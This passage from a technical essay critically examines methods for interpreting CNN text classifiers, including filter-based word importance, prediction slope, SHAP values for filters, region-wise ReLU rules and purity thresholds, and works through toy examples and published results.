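| Random 5% | 1,169 | 64.29% | 36.2 |
| All except the most important 5% | 22,194 | 74.52% | 79.7 |

An epoch is one pass through the training reviews. The test set contains about 5,000 reviews, so an accuracy near 84% has a standard error of about half a percentage point (own calculation). Cutting the vocabulary to the top 5% lowers accuracy by 0.66 points in the first series and 0.91 in the second. Those drops could be chance, but the drop at 1% is too large to be.

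The slightly higher accuracy at 10% is also within the noise, though the order of preprocessing might explain it. If Marzban and Crick removed the unimportant words before cutting the reviews to 250 words, a smaller vocabulary would mean that those 250 words covered more of each long review.

Training is faster because the embedding table is smaller. This doesn't support the importance score, since the network with random words trained just as fast. The table holds 94% of network (b)'s 2,476,097 parameters, and cutting the vocabulary to 1,169 words reduces the total to 256,697. Such a large share is typical of text CNNs. In *How Large a Vocabulary Does Text Classification Need?*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2019) report 97.6% for a news classifier with about 60,000 words. The speedup should be smaller for a user who keeps the embeddings fixed, because training then doesn't update the table.

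That leaves accuracy, which was 20 points higher with the important words than with the random ones. But most words in any vocabulary are rare, so a random 5% consists mostly of rare words. It covers only about 5% of the running text on average, which leaves roughly 12 words of a 250-word review. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If the stop-word list removes the 180 most common words, the next 1,169, which are the most frequent 5%, make up about 40% of the remaining text, or 100 words out of 250 (own calculation). A network that sees 100 words of each review should beat one that sees 12, so selecting words by frequency, without looking at the filters, should also beat selecting them at random.

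Accuracy also varies widely from one random vocabulary to another. Chen and colleagues repeatedly drew random vocabularies of 1,000 words for a text CNN that sorts news into four categories, and its accuracy ranged from 42.5% to 85.1%. Marzban and Crick report a single figure for their random words, which could lie anywhere in a similarly wide range.

The usual way to shrink a vocabulary is to drop all words below some frequency, which Chen and colleagues call the de facto standard. This works well, but their own method outperformed it across a range of classification tasks. Their method randomly replaces words with an empty placeholder during training, learns a separate dropout rate for each word, and keeps the words with the lowest rates. A ranking that uses information from the trained network could therefore plausibly beat frequency too, but Marzban and Crick did not compare the two.

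### Embedding length and word frequency

If importance is mostly embedding length, the ranking depends largely on which words have long embeddings. Network (b) gets its embeddings from Word2Vec, a program that learns them by predicting words from their neighbours (the CBOW variant) or neighbours from a word (skip-gram). The numbers in each embedding start close to zero. With the starting values that Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022) describe in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, an embedding of 100 numbers would have a Euclidean length of about 0.03 (own calculation). The embedding grows as the program encounters the word, so it will probably stay short if the word occurs only a few times.

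Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, examined embeddings of 100 numbers trained on 29,000 abstracts from theoretical physics. They used the skip-gram variant with settings that the program's developers had recommended for the IMDb reviews. An embedding's length increased with the word's frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then decreased. The longest embeddings included "june" (5.95, with 73 occurrences) and "school" (5.97, with 114), which appear in notes about where the authors presented a paper. "The" occurred 257,866 times, and its embedding had a length of 1.49. Schakel and Wilson explain that each context moves the embedding in its own direction, so the movements add up for a word with uniform contexts and partly cancel for a word that appears everywhere. "May" fits this explanation well. It occurred 2,229 times,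 but usually as a verb, and its embedding, at 2.23, is by far the shortest of the twelve months.

In ordinary text, more frequent words also tend to appear in more varied contexts, so the effects of frequency and variety on embedding length are hard to separate. Wilson and Schakel (2015) separated them in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* by altering the training text, 482 million words of Wikipedia pages. They replaced each occurrence of a chosen word with one of several invented words, using the first about half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on. These words had the same contexts but very different frequencies, and the more frequent ones had longer embeddings. In a second experiment, they held frequency constant and scattered some of the occurrences at random through the text, which made the embeddings shorter. Both experiments used the CBOW variant.

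Oyama and colleagues show more precisely that, in skip-gram, the squared length of a word's vector approximates the word's information gain, which measures how far the distribution of words near it differs from the distribution of words in general. Among words with more than 1,000 occurrences in a text of 17 million words, a straight line relating the two quantities accounted for 83% of the variation. "The" has an information gain of 0.04, and "stenella", a genus of dolphins, has 10.24. Information gain has no particular connection with sentiment. A word like "good", which can appear in a review of any film, should have a lower information gain than a name that appears only in reviews of one series.

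The length of a rare word's embedding depends on the number of training passes through the text. After 100 passes, rare words tended to have long embeddings, partly because a handful of occurrences always looks like an unusual set of contexts. But when Oyama and colleagues made only 10 passes through Wikipedia, words with fewer than 100 occurrences had shorter embeddings. Marzban and Crick don't report their number of passes, but they used the Gensim toolkit, which defaults to five, so rare words in network (b) probably have short embeddings and low importance.

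Another of Marzban and Crick's results supports this. They grouped the embeddings and the 160 slots into clusters of nearby vectors. Even with 2,000 clusters, the most they tried, one cluster held every slot and 2,486 words, about 200 times the average. Marzban and Crick conclude that training placed the filters in the region where most words are. A more likely explanation is that this region is near zero, where barely trained embeddings and small filter weights both end up. To get a high slot score, a word needs a long embedding that points in the same direction as the slot, and being close to the slot is not enough.

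A ranking by length therefore probably puts rare words at the bottom. The stop-words, which also have short embeddings, are already gone, so many of the top 1,169 words are likely to be fairly common. But length also depends on context, since words with distinctive contexts rank higher than equally common words without them. Only the overlap between the two lists would show how close they are, and anyone with the trained model could compute it in seconds.

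### Sufficient words and words the model used

A comparison with equally sized vocabularies chosen in other ways would show whether the filters contributed anything to the 84.42%:

| Other ways to choose 1,169 words | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| Most frequent words after removing stop-words | Whether simple counting does as well |
| Longest embeddings, ignoring the filters | Whether the filter weights improve the choice |
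| Highest importance with untrained, random filters | Whether it matters what the filters have learned |
| Random words with the same frequencies as the chosen ones | Whether the choice matters once the networks see equal amounts of text |

Each would need several training runs, and the last would also need several draws. If the most frequent words also reached 84%, the importance score could still be used to shrink a vocabulary, but there would be no reason to prefer it to counting word frequencies.

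Even if the important words won all four comparisons, this would show only that they are especially useful for training a new network, not that the old network relied on them. Suppose every favourable review contains both "great" and "recommend", but the old network responds only to "great". A new network trained without "great" would learn to use "recommend" and lose no accuracy, because the reviews would still contain enough information to classify them. In the second series, the new network can also change the embeddings, so it may use the remaining words differently from the old one.

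The network trained without the top 5% of words still reached 74.52% accuracy, almost 25 points above guessing, which shows how much other words can substitute for those ranked as most important.

To find out what the old network relied on, one has to keep its weights fixed and change its input. For instance, one can replace every word outside the top 5% with a neutral marker, keep all words in their positions, and count how often the label stays the same, then repeat the test replacing only the top 5%. Keeping the positions matters in network (b) because its dense layer has separate weights for each part of the review. The results need some caution because the network wasn't trained on reviews altered this way, and the markers themselves may cause part of any change. Replacing an equal number of other words with similar frequencies would help to estimate that part. Marzban and Crick mention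 a similar test, running the model with and without the words most vital to it, but only as future work.

### Prediction slope

The two authors proposed a different score a year later. Marzban and Crick (2021), in *Deep NLP Explainer*, feed a review to the network one word at a time and record how much the output changes with each new word. They call this change the prediction slope of the word. A word's importance is its average slope over all the documents that contain it:

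$$S_i = F(x_0,\dots,x_i) - F(x_0,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{importance}_j = \frac{1}{|D_j|}\sum_{D_j} S_i$$

F is the network's output for the text so far, and $D_j$ is the set of documents containing word j. This score corrects several faults of the first score. It has a sign, takes every layer into account, and works for any architecture, including the transformer it was tested on. It also measures what the trained model does with real text.

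Its weakness is that it credits each change to the word that happens to arrive last. Here is the toy classifier reading "the film not great", with the deciding sum in place of the output probability:

| Text so far | Deciding sum | Slope of the last word |
|---|---|---|
| the film | 0 | 0 |
| the film not | 0 | 0 |
| the film not great | −3 | −3 |

"Not" gets 0 and "great" gets −3, because filter B can respond to "not" only once another word follows it. In "the very great film", the slope of "great" is +1. Averaged over the two texts, "great" appears negative (−1) and "not" appears irrelevant. Deleting a word from the finished text would avoid this particular error. Removing "not" raises the sum from −3 to 1, so "not" would get −4. The paper's introduction describes a comparison with and without the word, but the formula compares beginnings of the text.

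Marzban and Crick compared the two scores by retraining, this time with 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5% of the vocabulary. The comparisons were again random words and the full vocabulary, along with an average of the two scores. On IMDb, both scores came close to the full vocabulary's 84% with only 2% of the words, and they did not differ significantly. The second task was to assign one of 20 tags to questions from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. A network with all 28,000 words reached 74% on this task. The filter-based score did slightly better than that with 0.5% of the words, about 140, while prediction slope fell behind with less than 2%.

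Retraining is probably not a sensitive test of which words a model uses, because two very different scores, a weighted embedding length and a measured effect on a transformer's output, do equally well on it. Their success on IMDb suggests that many small vocabularies contain enough evidence of sentiment, provided their words are common enough. Marzban and Crick also observe that the filter-based score's top words appear in more documents than the top words by prediction slope. This fits the suspicion that the filter-based score favours common words, but it is their only published evidence on frequency and compares just two lists of 100 words.

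### A signed score from the weights

For a network like (a), the weights themselves can provide a better ranking, without running the model on any reviews. Take a text in which every embedding is zero except that of a single word, and compute how much this word changes the deciding sum:

$$\text{signed}(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_j v_j \Big[\mathrm{ReLU}\big(b_j + \max(0,\ \max_s \langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{f}_j(s)\rangle)\big) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b_j)\Big]$$

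The inner maximum selects the slot in which the word scores highest, as global max-pooling would, and the second ReLU term subtracts what the filter outputs for an empty text. For the toy classifier, the two scores compare as follows:

| Word | Importance score | Signed score |
|---|---|---|
| great | 6 | +1 |
| dull | 6 | −2 |
| not | 5 | −2 |
| very | 1.5 | +0.25 |
| the, film | 0 | 0 |

"Great" gets only +1 because filter A adds 2 and filter B subtracts 1, which the importance score doesn't show. Multiplying filter B by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 no longer affects the result. Libovický also took a word's direction from the output weight. Network (b) has no fixed $v_j$, but one can put the word at each position of an otherwise empty text, run the whole network each time and record the change in z. The average change is a fair summary only if the changes are similar at different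 positions.

A word in an empty text has no neighbours, so this score misses everything that depends on combinations of words. "Not" gets −2 for its effect on filter B, but its −3 in filter A, which stops "not great" from counting as praise, has no effect in an empty text. Filter D from the previous section, which responds only to "not dull", would add nothing to any word's signed score. It would raise the importance score by 2 for "not" and "dull", but also for "great", even though D never responds to that word.

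## Connecting filters to the positive or negative decision

Word lists show what raises a filter's score, but the filter's effect on the label depends on how the network uses the pooled value. In network (a), each filter has one output weight, which determines whether a higher score pushes the decision toward positive or negative. If there are hidden units between pooling and output, that direction can change from one review to the next, although it hardly changed in the one published test on review text.

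### Class identity and influence

With two classes, a filter's class identity, as Jacovi and colleagues define it, is the sign of $v_j$. The margin between the filter's two weights doesn't matter, so a filter with weights of 0.51 and 0.50 has the same class identity as one with weights of 2 and −2.

The size of $v_j$ is not a safe measure of a filter's influence either. Let $\bar p_j$ be the average pooled value of filter j over a collection of reviews. The deciding sum then splits into two parts:

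$$\sum_j v_j\,p_j \;=\; \sum_j v_j\,\bar p_j \;+\; \sum_j v_j\,(p_j - \bar p_j)$$

The first part is the same for every review and works like a bias. Only the second part differs between reviews, and a filter with a constant pooled value adds nothing to it, however large its weight. A better measure of a filter's influence is therefore $|v_j|$ times the standard deviation of $p_j$, the typical distance of the pooled value from its average.

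Adding a filter E to the toy classifier shows the difference. All of E's weights are zero and its bias is 2, so it outputs 2 for every text. Its output weight is +5, and the network subtracts a constant 10 to cancel E's contribution, so every label stays the same. The table uses four texts: "the very great film", "the film not great", "the dull film" and "the film".

| Filter | Output weight | Pooled values in the four texts | Standard deviation | Influence |
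|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 2.25, 0, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| B | −1 | 1, 3, 0, 0 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| C | −1 | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| E | +5 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by weight would put filter E first, even though removing it along with the constant changes nothing. Rescaling filter B distorted the importance score but doesn't change the filter's influence. Influence does depend on the reviews, however. Filter C would have no influence in a collection without the word "dull".

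Trained networks contain filters that resemble E. For their small electronics model, Jacovi and colleagues print the slot scores of all ten filters in one favourable and one hostile review. Filters 0 and 9 both support the positive class. The winning n-gram of filter 0 scores 2.51 in the favourable review and 2.27 in the hostile one, while that of filter 9 scores 4.57 and 2.19 (own calculation). With equal output weights, filter 9 would account for about ten times as much of the difference between these two reviews as filter 0. Two reviews are too few to establish an average, but anyone with the model can compute the standard deviations over a whole test set.

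### Hidden units and region-wise rules

Now put a layer of hidden ReLU units between the pooled values and the output, using the notation introduced for network (b):

$$z = c + \sum_k a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(e_k + \sum_j V_{k,j}\,p_j\Big)$$

For any given review, each hidden unit is either on, with a total above zero, or off. Once we know the set S of units that are on, the ReLU drops out of the formula:

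$$z = \Big(c + \sum_{k\in S} a_k e_k\Big) + \sum_j \Big(\sum_{k\in S} a_k V_{k,j}\Big)\,p_j$$

This is a linear rule again, and the bracket in front of $p_j$ takes the place of $v_j$. All reviews with the same on-off pattern share the rule and together form a region. The earlier example of two features x and y, with units ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(x + y − 2) and output weights +1 and −2, has four regions:

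| Units that are on | Weight of x | Weight of y | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x − y only | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| x + y − 2 only | −2 | −2 | +4 |
| Both | −1 | −3 | +4 |

Feature x supports the positive class in one region and the negative class in two. Feature y never has a positive weight, so raising it never raises the output. A filter can therefore be tied to one class even in a network with hidden units, as long as its weight doesn't change sign between regions.

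*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) extends the formula to any number of hidden layers. Its method, Aletheia, runs the training data through the network, records the on-off pattern of every case, and computes one rule for each pattern that occurs. The rules are exact, and they also explain the local effects that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni computed in 2019. The effect of a small change in one pooled value, measured before the softmax, is the filter's weight in the region, which is the same for every review in that region. In network (b), each region's rule would have 944 weights.

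The difficulty is the number of regions. Thirty hidden units allow about a billion on-off patterns. Far fewer occur in practice, but there may still be almost one region for every case. Sudjianto and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers on about 7,900 credit records and found 7,423 regions, so listing a rule for each region would be hardly more global than explaining each record.

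### One rule for Yelp reviews

Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, applied Aletheia to a text CNN. They used 20,000 Yelp reviews for training, holding back a fifth of them to choose settings, and another 10,000 for testing. In preliminary runs, accuracy rose clearly with the number of filters, especially up to about 20 for each width. Varying the number of hidden units between 10 and 50 made no consistent difference. They settled on 50 filters for each of the widths 1, 2 and 3, followed by global max-pooling and 30 hidden units.

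Without further measures, this network had 621 regions and an accuracy of 90.7%. Zhao and colleagues then added an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of chosen weights to the training error and so drives many of them towards zero. They tried it on different layers of the output part, and a penalty of only 0.01 cut the number of regions to 25. Among the settings with fewer than ten regions, they chose the one that did best on the held-back reviews. That network had six regions and an accuracy of 90.67%. Three of the regions contained a single test review each, and the other three looked like this:

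| Region | Test reviews | Truly positive | Accuracy within the region | Accuracy of its rule on all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,755 | 43.5% | 81.9% | 90.67% |
| 2 | 2,957 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 2,285 | 0.9% | 99.0% | 81.2% |

The network's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.93 to 1 in region 2 and from 0 to 0.08 in region 3. In both regions, the linear rule affects only how confident the answer is. The difficult reviews are in region 1, which accounts for 92% of all errors (own calculation).

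When Zhao and colleagues applied region 1's rule to all 10,000 reviews, it was right exactly as often as the whole network (last column). So 150 filter weights and a constant seem to be enough to describe how this network's output part assigns labels. But the rule and the network could be equally accurate while mislabeling different reviews, so comparing their labels review by review would give firmer evidence.

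Zhao and colleagues then merged the regions using Aletheia, which groups neighbouring regions with similar rules, adds small groups to large ones nearby, and fits a new linear model to the data in each merged region. Only one region was left. Its rule is a new classifier built on the old filters, so its weights no longer come from the network and are a poor guide to how the network used those filters. Of the eight filters with the largest positive weights in region 1, only three are among the top eight after merging.

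As a check, they trained another network with a plain logistic output (a linear layer followed by a sigmoid), and it reached 90.84%. It classified 17 more reviews out of 10,000 correctly than the original network, a difference well within chance. Because training adjusts the filters together with the output layer, the new network has different filters, and a description of them would not apply to the old ones. When hidden units don't improve accuracy, it is better to leave them out, so that every filter has a fixed output weight from the start.

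Other data may need more than one rule. In Sudjianto and colleagues' experiments, merging left fewer than two rules on average for the credit records, without any loss. For points arranged in two concentric circles, merging to about nine rules lowered the AUC from 0.917 to 0.872. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.) Hidden units are useful for this kind of problem because no straight line can separate the two circles.

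More recent methods also try to reduce the number of regions. Cheng, Na and Li (2026), in *REALM*, train a network with a single hidden layer to imitate a deeper one, cluster its on-off patterns into a few groups, and fit a linear model to each group. The resulting rules therefore approximate a network that itself approximates the original, and they tested the method on tables and images, not on text. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) simplifies the network itself, for example by merging hidden units whose boundaries nearly coincide. In an illustration with an untrained network, the simplified network's outputs matched the original outputs with an R² of 0.998.

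### Filter 36

To interpret the weights, Zhao and colleagues listed the n-grams that the highest-weighted filters picked in the five most positive and five most negative reviews of a region. Many of them make sense. Filter 54, which supports the positive class, picked "highly recommended" and "I recommend". Filter 97, which has the most negative weight in region 1, picked "extremely salty", "was inedible" and "was bland".

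Filter 36, which reads single words, has the largest positive weight in region 1. In the five most positive reviews, it picked "seasonal", "night", "evening", "week" and "specials" there. In region 2, where it again has the largest weight, it picked "valley", "deer", "morning", "town" and "weekends". Most of these words concern times and occasions, and none clearly expresses praise.

At least two explanations are possible. Satisfied customers may write more often about evenings out and weekend visits, which would make these words a real but indirect sign of approval. Or nearly every review may contain such a word, so that the pooled value hardly varies and the filter mostly shifts the bias, as filter E does. Zhao and colleagues define importance by the size of the weight alone and don't publish the pooled values, so either explanation could be right. Their examples for filter 36 also come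 only from favourable reviews. If "night" gets the same score in complaints, the filter does little to separate them from favourable reviews, despite its large weight.

### SHAP values for filters

A year earlier, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, had scored filters separately for each review. They used Amazon electronics reviews and a network with 150 filters and a linear output. SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divide a single prediction among the model's inputs. Imagine revealing the inputs one at a time in random order and noting how much the expected output changes at each step. An input's SHAP value is its average change over all possible orders. For a linear model with independent inputs, this comes down to

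$$\phi_j = v_j\,(p_j - \bar p_j)$$

which is filter j's term in the second part of the deciding sum above. The global weight $v_j$ says what one more unit of pooled value would do in any review, while the SHAP value says how much this filter moved this review away from the average.

Comparing each filter with its average gives odd results. For "the very great film", with the four toy texts as the collection, filter A gets +1.69, filter B gets 0 and filter C gets +0.5. B lowers the sum by one point but gets 0 because that is its average effect. C outputs 0 but gets +0.5 because the text doesn't contain "dull".

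The sign of a SHAP value can therefore differ from the filter's class identity. In Zhao and colleagues' examples, filter 86 scores +1.192 for "no problems" in a favourable review and −0.206 for "never disconnect" in a mixed one, though its output weight is the same in both. If that weight is positive, as "no problems" suggests, then "never disconnect" activated the filter less than average but did not count against the product. Filter 120 scores +0.268 for "but perhaps even" and −0.276 for "the bloody thing". Perhaps it has a negative weight and responds to annoyance, or perhaps it has a positive weight and no phrase in the angry review activated it strongly. The sign of $v_{120}$ would show which is right, but the published examples include only the SHAP values.

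A single review can also be scored by comparing activations with zero instead of the average. *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze, 2020) multiplies each activation by its weight and divides the result by the sum of the absolute products, repeating this layer by layer if there are hidden units. In the same toy text, A's share is 0.69, B's is −0.31 and C's is 0. This is closer to what most readers would expect, since a filter with zero activation gets a zero share, but it gives full credit to filters like E that output the same value for every review.

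Averaging the absolute SHAP values over many reviews gives a global score for each filter. With a linear output, this score equals the filter's absolute weight times the average distance of its pooled value from the mean, so it measures nearly the same thing as the influence in the first table. Zhao and colleagues focused on ranking phrases instead. To keep one very high score in a single review from pushing a rare phrase to the top, they scored each phrase by its rank in the reviews where it was among the most important, with a deduction for phrases that were rarely among them. "Easy", "very pleased with" and "no problems" ranked highest for positive reviews, and "poor", "waste" and "terrible" for negative ones. The score ignores reviews where a phrase occurred but mattered little, so it can overstate how reliably the phrase indicates sentiment.

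### Duplicate filters

In one enthusiastic review of a television, four filters picked the same two words, "extremely pleased". Zhao and colleagues added up the SHAP values of filters that had picked identical n-grams, which gave 1.482 for this phrase. When they also merged overlapping n-grams, the total for "am extremely pleased with" was 3.749. Listing the filters separately would have greatly understated the phrase's importance.

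Duplicate filters also distort the global weights, and may even make a single filter's class identity meaningless. The appendix to *CUP* (2019) explains that the next layer receives the sum of similar filters' weighted outputs. If two filters always have the same pooled value p, the network adds $v_1 p + v_2 p = (v_1 + v_2)\,p$, so only the total of the two weights matters. If two exact copies with output weights of +3 and −2 replace filter A in the toy classifier, every label stays the same, but one copy has a positive class identity and the other a negative one, and both seem more important than B.

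Zhao and colleagues looked for duplicate filters by comparing the filters' weights with cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Because the filters had different widths, they compared stretches of k neighbouring slots and kept the highest similarity for each pair of filters. With single slots (k = 1), most of the 11,175 pairs had low similarity and only a few exceeded 0.6. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes an earlier experiment that agrees with this result. In it, RoyChowdhury and colleagues found far fewer similar filters in convolutional networks than similar units in fully connected ones.

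However, two filters with similar weights in one slot aren't necessarily duplicates. The second slots of filters A and B are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), so their cosine similarity is 1, although A supports the positive label and B the negative one. The similarity of the whole filters is −0.48. Comparing weights can also miss duplicates, since filters with quite different weights may still pick the same phrase in most reviews. Work on shrinking networks still uses cosine similarity. *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration* (2025), for example, averages a filter's similarity to all other filters in its layer. This average would be a bad choice for finding duplicates, because one exact copy among 150 filters raises it by less than 0.01.

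Correlating the filters' pooled values over a large set of reviews is more direct. If two filters' values rise and fall together, the network cannot use them independently on such reviews, whatever their weights. One can then treat the filters as a group, add up $v_j p_j$ within the group for each review, and take the standard deviation of that sum across reviews as their joint influence. The two copies of filter A have a joint influence of 0.97, the same as the original filter.

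## Finding the phrases a filter responds to in real text

The output weights show which way each filter moves the decision and how far, but naming a filter takes phrases that people actually write. The word lists for each slot don't supply them, because the top words seldom occur next to each other. Jacovi and colleagues therefore ran the trained network on a collection of reviews and examined the n-grams that its filters picked. Their procedure has five steps:

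1. For every filter and every review, record the pooled value, the n-gram behind it and the label that the network predicts.
2. For each filter, set a threshold, which is the lowest cut-off at which the predicted labels match the filter's class identity often enough.
3. Discard the n-grams below the threshold.
4. Sort the remaining n-grams into groups with similar slot scores.
5. For the best n-grams in each group, look for near-identical n-grams that fall below the threshold.

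The code from Jacovi and colleagues automates the first four steps on a random sample of the reviews. It doesn't support the fifth, so anyone who wants the near-misses has to write their own code to find them.

### Accidental n-grams

Global max-pooling returns a filter's highest score in a review, even if every score is low. Toy filter A responds to "great", but the review "the dull film" produces only two scores, −2 for "the dull" and −1 for "dull film". Max-pooling selects the −1, so the record for this review lists "dull film" under a filter that supports the positive label, although ReLU then turns the −1 into 0. Jacovi and colleagues call such n-grams accidental, and call an n-gram deliberate if it was selected because it scored highly.

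In trained networks ReLU removes few of the accidental n-grams, because even a filter's weak picks usually score above zero. Six of the ten filters support the negative class, yet each picked an n-gram from the favourable electronics review in the previous section. One picked "looking and offers", and two picked n-grams containing "fits perfectly", as did a positive filter. The negative filters' picks score between 0.92 and 2.11, while those of three of the four positive filters score 4.12 or more (own calculation, without biases). Anyone who read the record without the scores might think that two negative filters detect "fits perfectly".

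A threshold set on short texts may, in long texts, let through many n-grams that score highly only by chance, because long texts contain more n-grams. A filter of width 3 scores 18 n-grams in a 20-word sentence and 248 in a 250-word review. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would typically be 1.8 standard deviations above average in the sentence and 2.8 in the review (own calculation).

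In a network trained using each filter's highest score, a high score can be meaningful, but one has to check this for each filter. Madasu and Rao (2019), in *Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification*, replaced the highest score with the second-highest, third-highest and so on, and accuracy went up and down with no clear pattern. They concluded that the size of a score has no apparent connection with its importance. But they probably trained a new network for each setting. If so, their conclusion goes too far, because the filters would adapt to whichever value the output layer receives.

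### Purity and the threshold

To separate deliberate from accidental n-grams, Jacovi and colleagues compare each filter's pooled values with the network's predictions. Let $p_j^i$ be the pooled value of filter j in review i, $c^i$ the class that the network predicts for that review, and $c_j$ the filter's class identity. The purity of filter j at threshold t is

$$\text{purity}(j,t) = \frac{\big|\{i : p_j^i \ge t \ \text{and}\ c^i = c_j\}\big|}{\big|\{i : p_j^i \ge t\}\big|}$$

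For toy filter A, which supports the positive class, four short reviews are enough to show how this works:

| Review | N-gram picked by A | Pooled value of A | Deciding sum | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the very great film | very great | 2.25 | 1.25 | positive |
| great film | great film | 1 | 1 | positive |
| not great film | great film | 1 | −2 | negative |
| the film not great | the film | 0 | −3 | negative |

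At threshold 0, all four reviews count and two of them are positive, so the purity is 1/2. At threshold 1 it is 2/3, and at 2.25 it is 1. If we require a purity of at least 0.75 and try only the observed values as thresholds, we have to choose 2.25. That threshold also removes A's value for "great film". The deciding sum for that review then drops from 1 to 0, and the toy classifier's rule for ties changes the label to negative.

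Filter A picked the same n-gram with the same score in "great film" and "not great film", and the predictions differ only because filter B adds 3 points against the second review. A filter's purity therefore depends on the other filters. It also depends on the sample. Adding "the great film", which A scores at 2 and the network labels positive, raises the purity at threshold 1 to 3/4, so the threshold drops to 1 and "great film" is kept.

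Jacovi and colleagues tested whether a trained network relies on values below the thresholds by replacing ReLU with a function that sets those values to zero. They used MR, a set of about 10,000 sentences and snippets from movie reviews. With a required purity of 0.75, the change removed about 44% of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. Results on the electronics reviews were similar. Removing 99.99% of one MR filter's values did not harm the network.

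If the sample was the whole of MR, the remaining 0.01% is a single value. That filter's threshold is probably its highest value, which happened to come from a sentence with the matching label, so its 100% purity comes from a single match. Many useless filters can meet the requirement this way, so any report of purity should also give coverage, the share of reviews in which the filter reaches its threshold.

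The experiment supports the idea that the network can do without many of its weak signals, but it is less clear that purity is a good way to find them. The values below a threshold are a filter's smallest, so they contribute least to the deciding sum anyway. Jacovi and colleagues report no comparison with a simpler rule, such as removing the lowest 44% of each filter's values. Setting a value to zero can also change predictions even when it carries no information. Filter E from the previous section always outputs the same value, and a constant in the deciding sum cancels its contribution. At that value, two of the four toy predictions match E's class, so no threshold reaches a purity of 0.75 and all of E's output is discarded. Removing that output while keeping the constant would turn every label negative. Replacing discarded values with their average would avoid this.

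### Choosing the purity level

Jacovi and colleagues found by experiment that a required purity of 0.75 works well on collections with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. But if a network predicts "positive" for 80% of the reviews, even a constant filter with a positive class identity has a purity of 0.8, so its threshold would remove nothing. The required purity has to be well above the class's share of all predictions.

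How far a filter's purity should exceed what random picks would achieve is a matter of judgement. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) uses filters to detect students who exploit a learning program's hints and feedback instead of working through the problems. It keeps filters with a precision above 0.3, where precision is the same ratio as purity but uses the true labels instead of the network's predictions. A precision of 0.3 is five times what random picks would achieve, because only about 6% of the training examples show the behaviour (own calculation from the published accuracy, precision and recall). On balanced reviews, 0.75 is only one and a half times what random picks would achieve. The cut-off left 25,981 of 102,400 filters, and removing repeated and overlapping patterns reduced these to 210.

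Jacovi and colleagues note in a footnote that a filter's class agrees less often with the final label in a larger network, because more filters contribute to the decision. Suppose that all filters contribute independently and equally to the deciding sum, and that their contributions are normally distributed. When one filter contributes a standard deviation more than usual, the network predicts that filter's class 63% of the time with ten filters and 56% with fifty (own calculation). Requiring the same purity in a larger network therefore discards more n-grams.

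Real filters are not independent, since a delighted customer's review contains phrases that many of them respond to. This helps explain how more than half of the pooled values on MR could pass at 0.75. It also means a filter's purity can come largely from praise that other filters detect elsewhere in the same reviews.

### Clustering the slot scores

After discarding the accidental n-grams, Jacovi and colleagues examine all the remaining ones above the threshold, because looking only at the highest-scoring ones can miss a second kind of phrase. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) reports similar evidence from image classification, where examples from the middle of a unit's range revealed a known bias of the model that the unit's highest-scoring examples did not.

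To find the different kinds of phrases, Jacovi and colleagues treat the slot scores of each n-gram as a point in space, with three coordinates for a filter of width 3. They group the points with Mean Shift, an algorithm that repeatedly moves each point to the average of the points around it until it settles. Points that settle in the same place form a cluster. For one filter trained on Yelp reviews, the result was two clusters, with 83% and 17% of the n-grams:

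| N-gram | First slot | Second slot | Third slot | Total | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 | 1 |
| am so grateful | 2.59 | 3.27 | 4.07 | 9.93 | 1 |
| overall very worth | 3.84 | 1.86 | 4.22 | 9.92 | 1 |
| **Centre of cluster 1** | 0.75 | 1.97 | 2.79 | 5.51 | |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 | 2 |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 7.69 | 2 |
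| **Centre of cluster 2** | 2.87 | 2.17 | 0.12 | 5.16 | |

We calculated the totals ourselves. They are so close that ranking the phrases by score would mix the two kinds. In the first cluster, most of the score usually comes from a word of praise in the third slot, and in the second it comes from "go wrong" in the first two slots.

Jacovi and colleagues explain that "go wrong" appears in a filter that supports the positive class because, in Yelp reviews, it occurs overwhelmingly in phrases like "can't go wrong". The filter responds without the negation, and no n-gram with "not" or "n't" in the first slot passes its threshold. If the program splits "can't" into "ca" and "n't", as it splits "didn't" in the published electronics example, then "n't go wrong" doesn't pass the threshold and the filter responds to the n-gram that starts one word later. The filter would give the same score to a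 complaint about how often orders go wrong when the restaurant is busy.

The boundary between clusters can be vague. "Overall very worth" has a high score in its first slot, unlike the centre of its cluster. It is 3.4 from that centre and 4.2 from the centre of the other cluster (own calculation). Mean Shift doesn't require the user to choose the number of clusters, but it does need a radius that defines which points count as nearby, and a larger radius merges clusters. Phrases with similar slot scores may also have unrelated meanings, for example when both get most of their score from the third slot.

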